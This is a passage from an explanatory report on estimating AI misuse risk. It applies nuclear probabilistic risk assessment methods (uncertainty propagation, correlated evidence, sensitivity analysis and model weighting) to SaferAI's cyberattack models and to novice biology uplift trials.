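| 95th percentile | 0.026 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the true figure is above 0.01 | 12% | 21% |

The developer's estimate for each step is the same in both columns, but the mean is below the threshold of 0.01 in one and five times the threshold in the other. Even a partial correlation can push the mean past 0.01, which happens in this example once the correlation between the logarithms of the two probabilities reaches about 0.18.

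Longer chains are even more sensitive. Suppose five steps rest on the same evidence and the developer knows each probability fairly well, with a 95th percentile only twice the median. The mean for the whole chain is then about six times the product of the five separate means. Cyberattack models often have more than five steps, and few have inputs known this precisely.

The analyst groups the inputs that come from the same data, and in each run of the simulation the computer draws one value for the whole group. Drouin and colleagues note that two components of the same type can belong to different groups if their failure rates come from different records. An AI developer could do the same if it recorded which test, panel or incident database each input came from.

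They also warn against confusing this correlation with common-cause failure, in which a single cause makes several components fail. In an AI misuse model, a common cause could be an attacker stealing one administrator's password and using it to get past three steps. The correlation comes instead from shared evidence, such as uncertain evidence about how often attackers manage to steal such passwords. Accounting for one of these effects does not account for the other.

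Shared evidence also matters when a developer adds up scenarios. If the same panel's mistake affects all of them, treating their errors as independent gives the right mean for the total but too narrow a range. Assuming independence can also distort screening. A developer that dropped every scenario with a mean below 0.01 would discard the two-step example under that assumption, but keep it if it accounted for the shared evidence.

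The US nuclear PRA standard grades the rigour of each part of a risk model by capability category, from I to III. At Category I, an analyst may report a point estimate with an approximate range, but must first determine whether the state-of-knowledge correlation is important. If it is, the analyst must carry the distributions through the model, as Category II requires. Drouin and colleagues observe that proving the correlation unimportant can take as much work as including it, so an AI developer has good reason to include it from the start.

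The simulation also needs enough draws. The usual check is the standard error of the mean, which is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of draws. Drouin and colleagues advise repeating the simulation with more draws until that error is small or stops changing much. In the two-step example with shared evidence, rare and very large results dominate the mean. Even after capping each probability at 1, 10,000 draws leave a standard error of about 0.014, more than a quarter of the mean. Reducing it to a twentieth of the mean would take roughly 300,000 draws. A one-line model can easily run that many, but an analyst who reported the average of only 1,000 draws could easily land on the wrong side of a threshold.

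### How SaferAI turned judgements into distributions

The arithmetic for carrying uncertainty through a reactor risk model also works for AI without much trouble. Getting the input distributions is harder, because a nuclear analyst has failure records for pumps and valves, while an AI developer mostly has test scores and the opinions of specialists. In December 2025 SaferAI published one of the first systematic attempts to build distributions from both. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, and its companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), sets out the general method.

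The team built its scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. It narrowed the hundreds of possible combinations to nine by favouring common, realistic attacks where AI seemed likely to help. These range from amateurs sending phishing emails to a state conducting espionage, and include data theft, the sale of stolen access, denial-of-service attacks, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure. Each model multiplies the numbers of attackers and attempts by the success probabilities and damage to get an expected annual loss in dollars.

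The modellers first estimated what each factor would be without AI, using crime statistics, case studies and security companies' data, and one specialist reviewed each model. To check the reviews, the team once altered three of the twelve probabilities and their justifications before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This tested only one person on one model, but any developer could easily copy it.

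To add the effect of AI, the team used two benchmarks to link each risk factor to what an AI model can do. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions and measures each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them. The team picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, they asked specialists to estimate the value of a factor if that task were the hardest an AI model could reliably solve and attackers had full access to the model. Each answer gives one point on a curve from benchmark score to risk factor.

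Human experts answered these questions for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The experts followed a version of the Delphi method, in which they estimate privately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. For each factor and capability level, every expert gave four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. Asking for the confidence separately is meant to reduce overconfidence, because people asked for a 90% range tend to make it too narrow. With ten factors and five capability levels, each expert gave 50 such sets of numbers per round, and the process took weeks or months.

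For the other eight scenarios, the team used large language model (LLM) estimators, prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. One human specialist checked all the answers for implausible values. The team also ran the LLM estimators on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human estimators.

The team then turned each set of answers into a distribution. It fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1, for probabilities. It used a PERT distribution for quantities such as the number of attackers. A PERT distribution is a beta distribution stretched between a minimum a and a maximum b, and its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where m is the most likely value. The team treated an expert's best guess as the most likely value, because research on elicitation suggests that this is what people usually report.

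The team then ran a single Monte Carlo loop. Each run picks one expert at random, draws every factor from that expert's distributions, and calculates the expected annual loss. Using one expert per run keeps each person's answers together. Suppose one expert puts both steps of the two-step example at 1 in 1,000 and another puts both at 1 in 200. Picking one expert per run gives a mean of 0.013 attacks a year. Choosing an expert separately for each step gives 0.009, because some runs pair one expert's low estimate with the other's high estimate. The two means also fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

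Sampling this way captures only part of the state-of-knowledge correlation. It covers differences between experts, but it draws each chosen expert's factors separately, so the range will be too narrow if an expert is wrong in the same direction about every factor. All nine experts also worked from the same baseline figures and benchmark descriptions, so they may have shared mistakes that sampling from their answers cannot reveal.

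The single loop also leaves out chance variation in losses from year to year, covering only epistemic uncertainty about the expected loss. The team chose not to add an inner loop for that variation, to keep the method simple. The results therefore support only claims that the team is X% confident that the *expected* annual damage exceeds $Y. The companion paper's abstract describes stronger claims, of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damages", and a regulator could easily confuse the two.

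### What the nine models showed

Murray and colleagues compared expected loss at three levels of AI capability: no AI, the best AI of October 2025, and an AI model able to do every task in both benchmarks. In almost all of the nine scenarios, the distribution of expected loss was flatter and wider at each higher level. This is reasonable because the experts had never seen an AI model at the top level, but it makes the estimates least precise for the models that matter most. No single factor explained most of the spread, so better data on any one factor would not have narrowed the range much.

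The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew with the difficulty of the task. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, which may explain some of the difference. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's, as someone who takes the disagreement seriously would. The rank correlation between distance from the group and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across the experts, with an average of 0.38, so some of them probably stated their uncertainty poorly. One expert gave a value three times lower than the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same answer for every capability level.

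For probabilities, the LLM estimators differed from the human experts by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities, their estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if an estimator halves the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, the total falls to an eighth. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the LLMs'. The LLM estimators also agreed with one another more closely than the human experts did, and their uncertainty didn't grow steadily with capability as the humans' did. Since eight of the nine scenarios rely on LLM estimators alone, their published ranges are probably too narrow.

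The shape of the distributions also partly explains an odd result from the models. The AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, but lowered it in espionage and in ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The LLM estimators estimated that current tools might hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean even if the middle of the distribution stays the same. Some of the drop therefore comes from one set of estimators being more confident than another, which a reader who saw only the means could mistake for AI making espionage less dangerous.

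### How far to trust the numbers

Murray and colleagues advise against using the models' exact figures for decisions. They consider the models useful for comparisons, such as which attacks to defend against first, and for showing experts exactly where they disagree. This is hard to reconcile with the companion paper, where they write that ranges and Monte Carlo propagation let them make overall claims with high confidence. The more cautious position is better, given the weaknesses they list.

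One weakness is that the models treat the number of attackers and the probability of success as independent, although more criminals would presumably try an attack that works more often. If both rise together, the mean of their product is higher than the models show, for the same reason as with the two valves. Murray and colleagues also assumed that alternative routes to the same goal are independent, and set the "leak" term, which represents routes left out of the model, to zero.

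The damage from a cyberattack probably has a fat tail, meaning that rare, enormous losses contribute much of the average. The experts gave ranges around an average, which is a poor way to elicit the chance of an extraordinary event, and Murray and colleagues expect the total risk to come out too low as a result. The PERT distribution adds to the problem because it has a fixed maximum, so the simulation can never draw a larger loss. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

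Other simplifications push the estimates up. The risk models assume that attackers get full use of the AI model despite its safeguards, and they leave out any improvements defenders make to their own tools. Nobody has worked out whether these errors roughly cancel.

The largest problem by late 2026 is that AI has become too capable for one of the two benchmarks, Cybench. When the SaferAI team ran its models in October 2025, it took 55% as the best Cybench score and treated a perfect score as hypothetical. Six months later, *claude mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks Anthropic tested, in each of ten attempts. Anthropic called the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative". The same model solved 83% of CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks that the SaferAI team had considered but not used.

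The SaferAI models used a BountyBench score of 12.5%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* page lists results for only ten AI agents, with 28% of agent and task combinations filled in, which is too little to place current models on the scale. Developers have moved to harder tests. For its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, Anthropic highlighted ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and a test based on flaws in the Firefox browser. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning in Stanford's AI Index that evaluations meant to be challenging for years were saturating in months.

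A perfect score shows only that a model is at least as capable as the hardest task requires. On Cybench, every current frontier model therefore sits at the end of the curve, however much more it can do, and the experts' ranges were widest there. The SaferAI method calls for benchmarks on which the best models score well below the maximum, so Cybench no longer qualifies. Replacing it would mean asking the experts to redo all the affected estimates. A developer using this method would have to plan to do this perhaps every year and state the date of the mapping next to each result.

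### What a randomised trial does as an input

Measuring uplift directly avoids some of these problems. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, whose safety filters were turned off. The tasks used harmless materials and stood in for the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

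Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

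Suppose a modeller takes from the main result the factor by which AI multiplies a novice's chance of getting through the laboratory stage. The point estimate of 0.79 would make the risk about a fifth lower with AI, but the interval runs from a quarter of the risk without AI to more than two and a half times that risk. If the estimate without AI were 0.005 attacks a year, the estimate with AI would be anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.013, a range that includes the threshold of 0.01. "No significant difference" is a fair description of the trial, but entering it as a factor of exactly 1 would discard this range.

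The estimate also depends on how the modeller samples the interval. If the modeller treats the interval as roughly lognormal, the mean factor is about 0.95, and there is about a 35% chance that AI raises the success rate. If the factor applies to two stages of the attack, drawing a separate value for each lowers the estimated risk by about 9%. Drawing one value for both is correct, because both come from the same trial, and it raises the estimated risk by about 32%. With the narrower interval from the pooled analysis, the shared draw adds only about 11% to the mean.

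Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. Their participants were beginners with four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those in the AI group never uploaded an image to the model. A more practised group might have got more help from the same models.

The trial also offered a rare chance to check expert elicitation against an outcome. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result in advance: 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and the forecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%. All three groups overestimated both numbers, and sampling one expert at a time would miss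 a shared error like this. The results suggest that a panel for an AI risk model should include good forecasters as well as subject specialists. But this was one trial with few successes, so it is weak evidence about which group would be most accurate next time.

Those forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, with a median of 0.3%. Learning the result of the trial lowered the median to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, they roughly doubled their estimate of the risk. A model in which all the risk came from novices using AI would have given a fivefold increase. The forecasters presumably thought that much of the risk comes from other sources, including laboratory accidents,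 which their definition covered.

The trial's interval is also out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for a DNA assembly task. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who asked for materials as asking for the right ones. The paper found that only 29 went on to use the right materials and method, and 12 of those succeeded. Bad advice from the AI models was often the reason the others did not use the right materials and method. The paper also reports that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

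This correction leaves the overall success rate at 12 in 60 but changes where people failed. On the original count, 12 of the 56 people who had the right materials (21%) succeeded at the hands-on work. On the new count, 12 of 29 did (41%). If a newer AI model gave everybody correct advice, overall success would be about 21% based on the original count and about 41% based on the new one, assuming that those who went wrong earlier were equally good with their hands. The errors in the two steps are again linked, but in opposite directions, because an analyst who overestimates one step must underestimate the other to match the same total. Drawing the two independently would make the range too wide here.

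Another experiment, with AI models from the same period, gives a very different input. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The low end of that interval is just above the high end of the laboratory trial's interval. Both intervals are valid, since each describes the sampling error in its own experiment. A modeller could reasonably use the computer result for the planning stage of an attack and the laboratory result for the practical stage, or decide that the practical stage is the bottleneck and use only the laboratory result. Propagating either interval would not show how much the model's result depends on that choice, however many draws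 were used.

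## What should be done when the model itself is in doubt?

Every draw in a Monte Carlo simulation uses the same formula. In the two-step example, the computer may try 300,000 pairs of values for p₁ and p₂, but it always multiplies them, because the developer assumed that an attacker must get through both steps. Some attackers might be able to skip one, for instance by buying stolen access to the target's network. The simulation cannot reveal this. Its distribution shows how far off the result could be if the formula is right, and extra draws only make that estimate more precise.

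If one step were enough, the model would be 1,000 × p₁, with a mean of about 2.7 successful attacks a year. The two-step model has a mean of 0.050 when both steps rest on the same evidence and 0.007 when they don't. Its 95th percentile is at most 0.1, so a reader could not tell from the published range that the mean might be about 2.7.

Nuclear analysts have met the same problem. El-Shanawany, in *Propagating Uncertainty in Phenomenological Analysis into Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, reports that in earlier case studies of auxiliary feedwater pumps, which supply emergency cooling water, model uncertainty about the success criteria, such as how many pumps the plant needs, was orders of magnitude larger than parameter uncertainty. El-Shanawany gives no figures for those studies, but the pump data in the paper's own example show how this can happen. Each of two pumps fails to start with probability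 0.001, and a common cause disables both with probability 0.0001. The system fails about once in 10,000 demands if one pump is enough, and about once in 500 if the plant needs both. The inputs are uncertain by a factor of two or five either side of the median, while changing the number of pumps needed multiplies the failure probability by about 20.

Doubts like this are easily lost when one group of specialists passes results to another. In El-Shanawany's main example, operators must inject nitrogen to keep a gas-cooled reactor shut down. The people who model the physics give the people who estimate human error a single cautious figure for the time available, three hours. When El-Shanawany replaced it with an illustrative range of 3 to 24 hours, the estimated chance of operator failure fell from 0.001 to about 0.00065, and a valve fault overtook operator error as the largest contributor.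 Similarly, at an AI company, the team that tests the AI model passes its results to the team that builds the risk model, and a single benchmark score can leave out just as much uncertainty.

### Adopting a consensus model

One response is to use a model that the field already accepts. Drouin and colleagues define a consensus model as one that has a published basis, has been peer reviewed, and is widely used by an appropriate group of stakeholders. For a regulatory decision, the NRC must also have used or accepted it for that specific application. One example is the Poisson model, which treats initiating events as independent and equally likely at any time. Some models of how coolant-pump seals leak also qualify, so that long-standing dispute is partly settled.

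An analyst who adopts a consensus model doesn't have to examine the alternatives, but still has to put distributions on the model's parameters. An issue can have two consensus models, as common-cause failure does, provided they give similar results. If the results differ, neither counts as a consensus model, and the analyst has to treat the difference as model uncertainty.

However, Drouin and colleagues note that many consensus models are somewhat conservative, which can mask other contributors to risk. If an analyst overstates the risk from one kind of accident, the others look small by comparison. There is also no agreed list of consensus models. The Electric Power Research Institute had compiled candidates, but the NRC had not reviewed them when it revised its guidance in 2017. The NRC therefore recognizes consensus models one application at a time, based on its experience with their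 earlier use.

### Finding the assumptions that could change the decision

Where there is no consensus model, the main tool in nuclear risk assessment is sensitivity analysis. In slides from March 2026, *Integrated Risk Informed Decision Making*, Ferrante (2026) puts the question as "what if we are incorrect in our assumptions". A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) contains far too many assumptions to test them all equally, so Drouin and colleagues have the analyst list the sources of model uncertainty, drop those that don't affect the decision or that a consensus model covers, and recalculate the result for the rest. An assumption is "key" if a credible alternative, meaning one with a sound technical basis, could push the result up to or past the threshold.

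The quickest check is to set an event's probability to 1 and recalculate the risk. The ratio of the new risk estimate to the old one is the event's risk achievement worth. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a plant with an estimated core-damage frequency of 3 in 100,000 a year and a limit of 5 in 100,000. The limit is about 1.7 times the estimate, so an event with a lower ratio cannot push the estimate over the limit by itself, whatever model the analyst uses for it.

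In the two-step example with separate evidence, the mean is 0.007 and the threshold 0.01, so the largest tolerable ratio is about 1.4. Making either step certain, which amounts to assuming that one step is enough, raises the mean to 2.7, a ratio of about 375, so neither step passes the check. This will be typical of AI misuse models. In a chain of multiplied probabilities, making a step certain divides the result by that step's probability, so the check can clear only steps that attackers nearly always pass. A reactor has many redundant systems, and the check clears more of them.

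The developer then has to use realistic alternatives. The mean for each step is 0.0027, and the result reaches the threshold if any one mean rises to about 0.0038. The developer would have to argue that no credible model of that step gives a mean 40% higher, which is hard when the inputs are uncertain by a factor of ten. If the overall mean already exceeds the threshold, as it does with shared evidence, Drouin and colleagues treat every relevant assumption as key.

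Testing assumptions one at a time can miss combinations. Suppose one credible alternative raises the number of attempts by 30% and another raises p₁ by 30%. Each alone raises the mean to about 0.009, just under the threshold, but together they raise it to 0.012. Drouin and colleagues therefore ask analysts to group assumptions that affect the same part of the risk model. They also note that analysts commonly vary a number by a factor of 2, 5 or 10, and warn that this means little unless the analyst can justify the factor.

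The guidance on unbuilt reactors fits AI particularly well. Designers have no operating records, so they assume that crews will run the plant as intended and that generic failure data apply. Drouin and colleagues want designers to document each assumption and its basis, and tell applicants to expect the regulator to hold them to these assumptions as the design progresses. Before release, an AI developer must similarly assume how many people will misuse the AI model and how well the safeguards will work.

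A similar idea has begun to appear in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) ask developers to look for "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are untrue but "true enough" for the decision. They tried their method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and judged this search to be one of the most valuable additions to current practice. The evidence is thin, since they invented the company and played the roles themselves. Still, a key assumption should be judged by whether it is true enough for the decision, because a simplification can be good enough for ranking safeguards but not for comparing a risk with a threshold.

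### Weighting rival models

An analyst can also weight rival models by their credibility, as the NRC's 1990 study of severe accidents (NUREG-1150) did. The overall mean is then the weighted average of the models' means. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee proposed a similar approach for earthquake hazard in 1997.

Suppose the developer in the two-step example is 99% confident that attackers need both steps and gives 1% to the view that one is enough. With shared evidence, the overall mean is:

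0.99 × 0.050 + 0.01 × 2.7 ≈ 0.077 attacks a year

A 1% doubt has raised the mean by half. If the evidence for the two steps is separate, a doubt of about one in 900 would raise the mean from 0.007 to the threshold. But if the developer gave 1% to the view that no attack could ever succeed, the mean would fall by only 1%.

The weighted mean of 0.077 can be hard to interpret because it is far from both models' results, 0.050 and 2.7. The weighting also barely changes most of the distribution, and the chance that the true figure exceeds 0.01 stays at about 21%. The old objection to the Reactor Safety Study, that no list of models is ever exhaustive, applies here too. For AI it seems better to show each model's result separately, with the weights and the combined mean beside them, so that a reviewer who would give the one-step model a 5% weight can recalculate the mean.

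### The chance that the argument is flawed

A weight on a named rival still leaves out mistakes that nobody has spotted. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that when a calculated risk is very small, the chance of such a mistake can matter more than the calculation. If a report concludes that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion, it has given the probability on the condition that its argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe, A for the argument being sound and ¬A for its being flawed. Then:

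P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and its argument looks solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. If the catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance of happening given such a flaw, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the overall probability, making it about a thousand times the report's figure.

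Ord and colleagues defend one in a thousand as a plausible rate of serious flaws. One statistical study estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. Calculations with many steps have many chances for error. An influential safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven put the risk of destroying the Earth by producing "strange matter" below 2 in a billion a year. Its argument had about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw, far larger than the estimated risk.

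The collider's safety argument turned out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be alive to observe it if the Earth had been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this only after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was lower, at less than one in a trillion a year, so a flaw in a safety argument does not necessarily mean that the danger is greater.

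Ord and colleagues divide possible failures into errors of theory, model and calculation. The American designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant theory, but their model neglected the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the actual yield was 15. Calculation errors include arithmetic mistakes and software bugs. These don't fit well into parameter, model or completeness uncertainty, and a sensitivity analysis that runs on the same faulty code won't find them. The best remedy is for someone else to rebuild the calculation independently.

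The hardest term to estimate is P(X | ¬A), the probability of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it. They suggest working backwards from the decision. For the Large Hadron Collider, they supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from an event that would kill 6.5 billion people. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no argument that it was. Physicists had been far more confident. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human argument is reliable enough to support such a figure.

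The same method works for the two-step example. In the version with separate evidence, the mean of 0.007 is under the threshold. With a 1% chance that the risk model is seriously wrong, the overall mean stays below 0.01 only if the developer expects fewer than about 0.3 attacks a year in the case where the model is wrong. People can argue about that claim, but it is hard to check quickly, because at 0.3 attacks a year, roughly three years out of four would have no attack.

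Ord and colleagues accept that extra uncertainty can generally lower a risk estimate as easily as raise it, but they point out that a tiny estimate has almost no room to fall. Their argument therefore matters most for claims of extremely low risk, such as a one in a million chance that an AI model helps to start a pandemic. It matters much less for an estimated 20% chance of a costly cyberattack. They also deny that their argument would forbid every act that can't be perfectly proved harmless. Dropping a pencil, they say, has no plausible way of destroying the world, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. AI misuse does have plausible routes to harm, so a developer can't dismiss doubt about its risk estimate on the same grounds.

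Independent arguments reduce the chance of a flaw but never eliminate it. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments: any black holes would evaporate; stable ones would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and so would also have shown up in natural collisions; and old stars would not have survived if the dangerous kind existed. Each later argument guards against a failure in the earlier ones. An AI developer could similarly support a risk model with evidence that doesn't depend on it, such as the record of attempted misuse on the developer's own service.

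### Structural choices in AI risk models

Four choices of structure can change an AI risk estimate by more than most of its input ranges do.

One source of doubt is how to get from a benchmark score to real-world uplift. Jackson and colleagues write that benchmarks are most useful for showing that a capability exists, not for measuring how likely or how damaging its use would be. Evaluators design benchmarks to be reproducible under simplified conditions, while a risk model has to account for opponents who adapt. Modellers can fill the gap with expert elicitation, but they still have to choose a curve to connect the experts' answers. As an invented example, suppose experts put a step's success probability at 1 in 1,000 if the AI model can solve an easy task and 1 in 100 if it can solve a hard one, and a new model scores halfway between. A straight line gives 0.0055, a straight line on a logarithmic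 scale gives 0.0032, and a modeller who thinks the AI model is no help until it can solve the hard task would use 0.001. With two such steps and 1,000 attempts a year, the same expert answers therefore give estimates of 0.03, 0.01 or 0.001 successful attacks a year.

Modellers also have to decide whether AI changes the probability of a step or its cost. A step-probability model assumes that an attacker tries once and either passes or gives up. A cost model gives the attacker a budget and calculates how many tries it buys. If an attacker who has passed the first step can afford ten tries at the second, the expected number of successful attacks rises almost tenfold, although p₁ and p₂ have not changed. Automation can have this effect by making attempts cheaper, even if it doesn't make each one better. But repetition helps only if the tries fail for separate reasons. If the target has already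 repaired the flaw, every try will fail. The cost model seems the better choice for scanning thousands of companies for weaknesses, and step probabilities for an attack that would be detected if it failed.

A third choice is between SaferAI's scenario models and the Bayesian networks that Jackson, Raman and others proposed for setting thresholds. These networks have variables for attackers, AI capabilities and defences, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values its input variables can take.

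A network can show a dependence between steps that is easy to miss in a chain. Suppose that one attacker in ten is skilled and passes each step 1% of the time, and the others never pass either. The average success rate for each step is 1 in 1,000, and multiplying the averages gives a one-in-a-million chance of passing both. The true figure is one in 100,000, because only skilled attackers reach the second step. The chain formula gives the right answer if p₂ is the probability for attackers who have passed the first step, but an expert who imagines an average attacker will supply the wrong number. In a network, skill is a separate variable that affects both steps.

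Networks have the drawback of needing more probabilities. A yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no causes needs 32, and one with ten needs 1,024. Standard networks also cannot represent attackers and defenders responding to each other, because they cannot contain loops. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on which structure suits which kind of AI risk. For setting a threshold, the network's explicit treatment of defences is attractive, but SaferAI's models come closer to being checkable by a reviewer, because they break an attack into recognisable steps. The people who made this comparison worked on one proposal or the other, and Jackson and colleagues don't claim to have settled it.

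The last choice is whether to let the number of attackers depend on how often attacks succeed. SaferAI's models do not. In the two-step example with shared evidence, suppose the number of attempts rises by about a quarter whenever the success rate rises tenfold. Even this weak response more than doubles the mean, from 0.050 to about 0.11. If defenders react more strongly than attackers, so that a tenfold higher success rate leads to about a fifth fewer attempts, the mean falls to about 0.024. Jackson and colleagues describe most current models as snapshots of one attack against a fixed defence. They say that modellers could add such reactions, but only with many more uncertain parameters, or could keep the models simple and replace them often.

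### Using several models at once

The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop largely agreed that the field should expect to need several risk models, for two reasons. First, different decisions call for different models, since one that is good at showing whether a threshold has been crossed may be poor at showing which safeguard helps most. Second, comparing models with different assumptions should raise confidence where they agree and, where they disagree, show which assumptions matter and need work.

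Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement between models on rankings may be more useful than agreement on amounts. Two models might give very different estimates of annual damage and still rank the same safeguard above another. This is right for choosing safeguards, but a developer deciding whether a risk is below a threshold needs the amount.

They also point to Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by how well it has predicted. Weather forecasters use it successfully, but they can check their models against the weather every day. Catastrophic AI misuse provides very little data for such checks. In the two-step example, a year without a successful attack would reduce a 1% weight on the one-step model only to about 0.4%. For some time, the weights on AI risk models will mostly come from expert judgement.

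Agreement between models is also weaker evidence if they share their inputs. If two teams rely on the same benchmarks and consult the same few specialists, any mistakes in those sources will affect both models. Ord and colleagues likewise advise that multiple arguments must be independent to reduce the chance of a flaw. A second model helps most when a different team builds it on different evidence.

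### Does AI risk modelling have a consensus model?

Some parts of AI risk modelling are close to settled. Few people dispute that expected harm is frequency times probability times size, or that simulation is a sound way to carry distributions through that formula. In cybersecurity, MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the steps attackers take, gives modellers a common vocabulary. Jackson and colleagues call it a good starting point and say that nothing equivalent exists for chemical and biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control. FAIR, the most mature method for quantifying ordinary cyber risk, was designed with human attackers in mind and cannot trace how a particular AI capability makes a particular attack possible.

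None of these settles a modeling choice that affects the result. No published, reviewed and widely adopted model links a benchmark score to uplift, or describes how success affects the number of attackers. By the NRC's definition, the AI field has a consensus on arithmetic and is only beginning to form one on vocabulary, so a developer can't skip the sensitivity analysis by arguing that its method is standard.

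Jackson and colleagues raise the possibility that many groups could share components, such as common lists of attacker steps. This would make models easier to build and compare, and might lead to consensus models. It would also make the models less independent, so a mistake in a shared component would appear in all of them and look like agreement. This risk is small for shared vocabulary but much larger for shared numbers, or for shared curves that turn test scores into probabilities. It would be better for separate teams to keep making their own estimates of the numbers and curves until there are enough real incidents to test them against.

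## How can a developer disclose the risks its model leaves out?

For a known omission, a developer can state what is missing from its model, why, and how much it could matter. Comparing risk models or running a sensitivity analysis won't reveal omissions nobody has noticed, because both methods only vary what somebody has already thought of. Two teams can disagree about every number and still leave out the same kind of attack. To address these unnoticed omissions, the developer can report how often events have surprised it before and what would limit the damage next time.

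### Extending, screening and narrowing

If a nuclear operator's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) omits something relevant to a decision, the operator can extend the PRA, show that the omission is negligible, or change its request so that the omission no longer matters. Drouin and colleagues warn that Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff will probably reject an application with unjustified omissions.

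If a risk left out of a nuclear plant's model could change the decision and the NRC has endorsed a standard for modelling it, the operator has to model it to that standard or narrow its request. If no standard exists, the operator may submit a rough estimate. No AI risk has an endorsed modelling standard, so by the same logic an AI developer could submit rough estimates for every risk it left out.

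Analysts call the second option screening. They can screen out some hazards without calculation, such as an avalanche at a plant in the desert. But Drouin and colleagues say an operator can't drop a hazard just because the plant meets its design rules, since a plant can meet them and still have a risk too large to ignore. It also can't drop an accident by assuming that staff would step in and recover, and has to calculate how likely that is. AI developers may be tempted to make the equivalent arguments, that the model is below their capability threshold or that their safeguards would catch the problem.

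In numerical screening, the rule of thumb is that each dropped accident sequence should contribute less than 1% of the risk from its hazard, and all dropped sequences together less than 5%. The second limit takes precedence because otherwise an analyst could split one serious accident into many small ones and drop them all. AI misuse scenarios are easy to split by target, country or type of attacker. Forty omitted scenarios at 0.9% each would add up to 36% of the risk.

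Ruling out the extreme version of a hazard doesn't rule out milder versions. If a once-a-century flood could pose too much risk, the operator has to model floods, even if the largest conceivable flood is rare enough to ignore. Similarly, a developer that dismisses attacks on national power grids as too rare still has to consider attacks on small water utilities.

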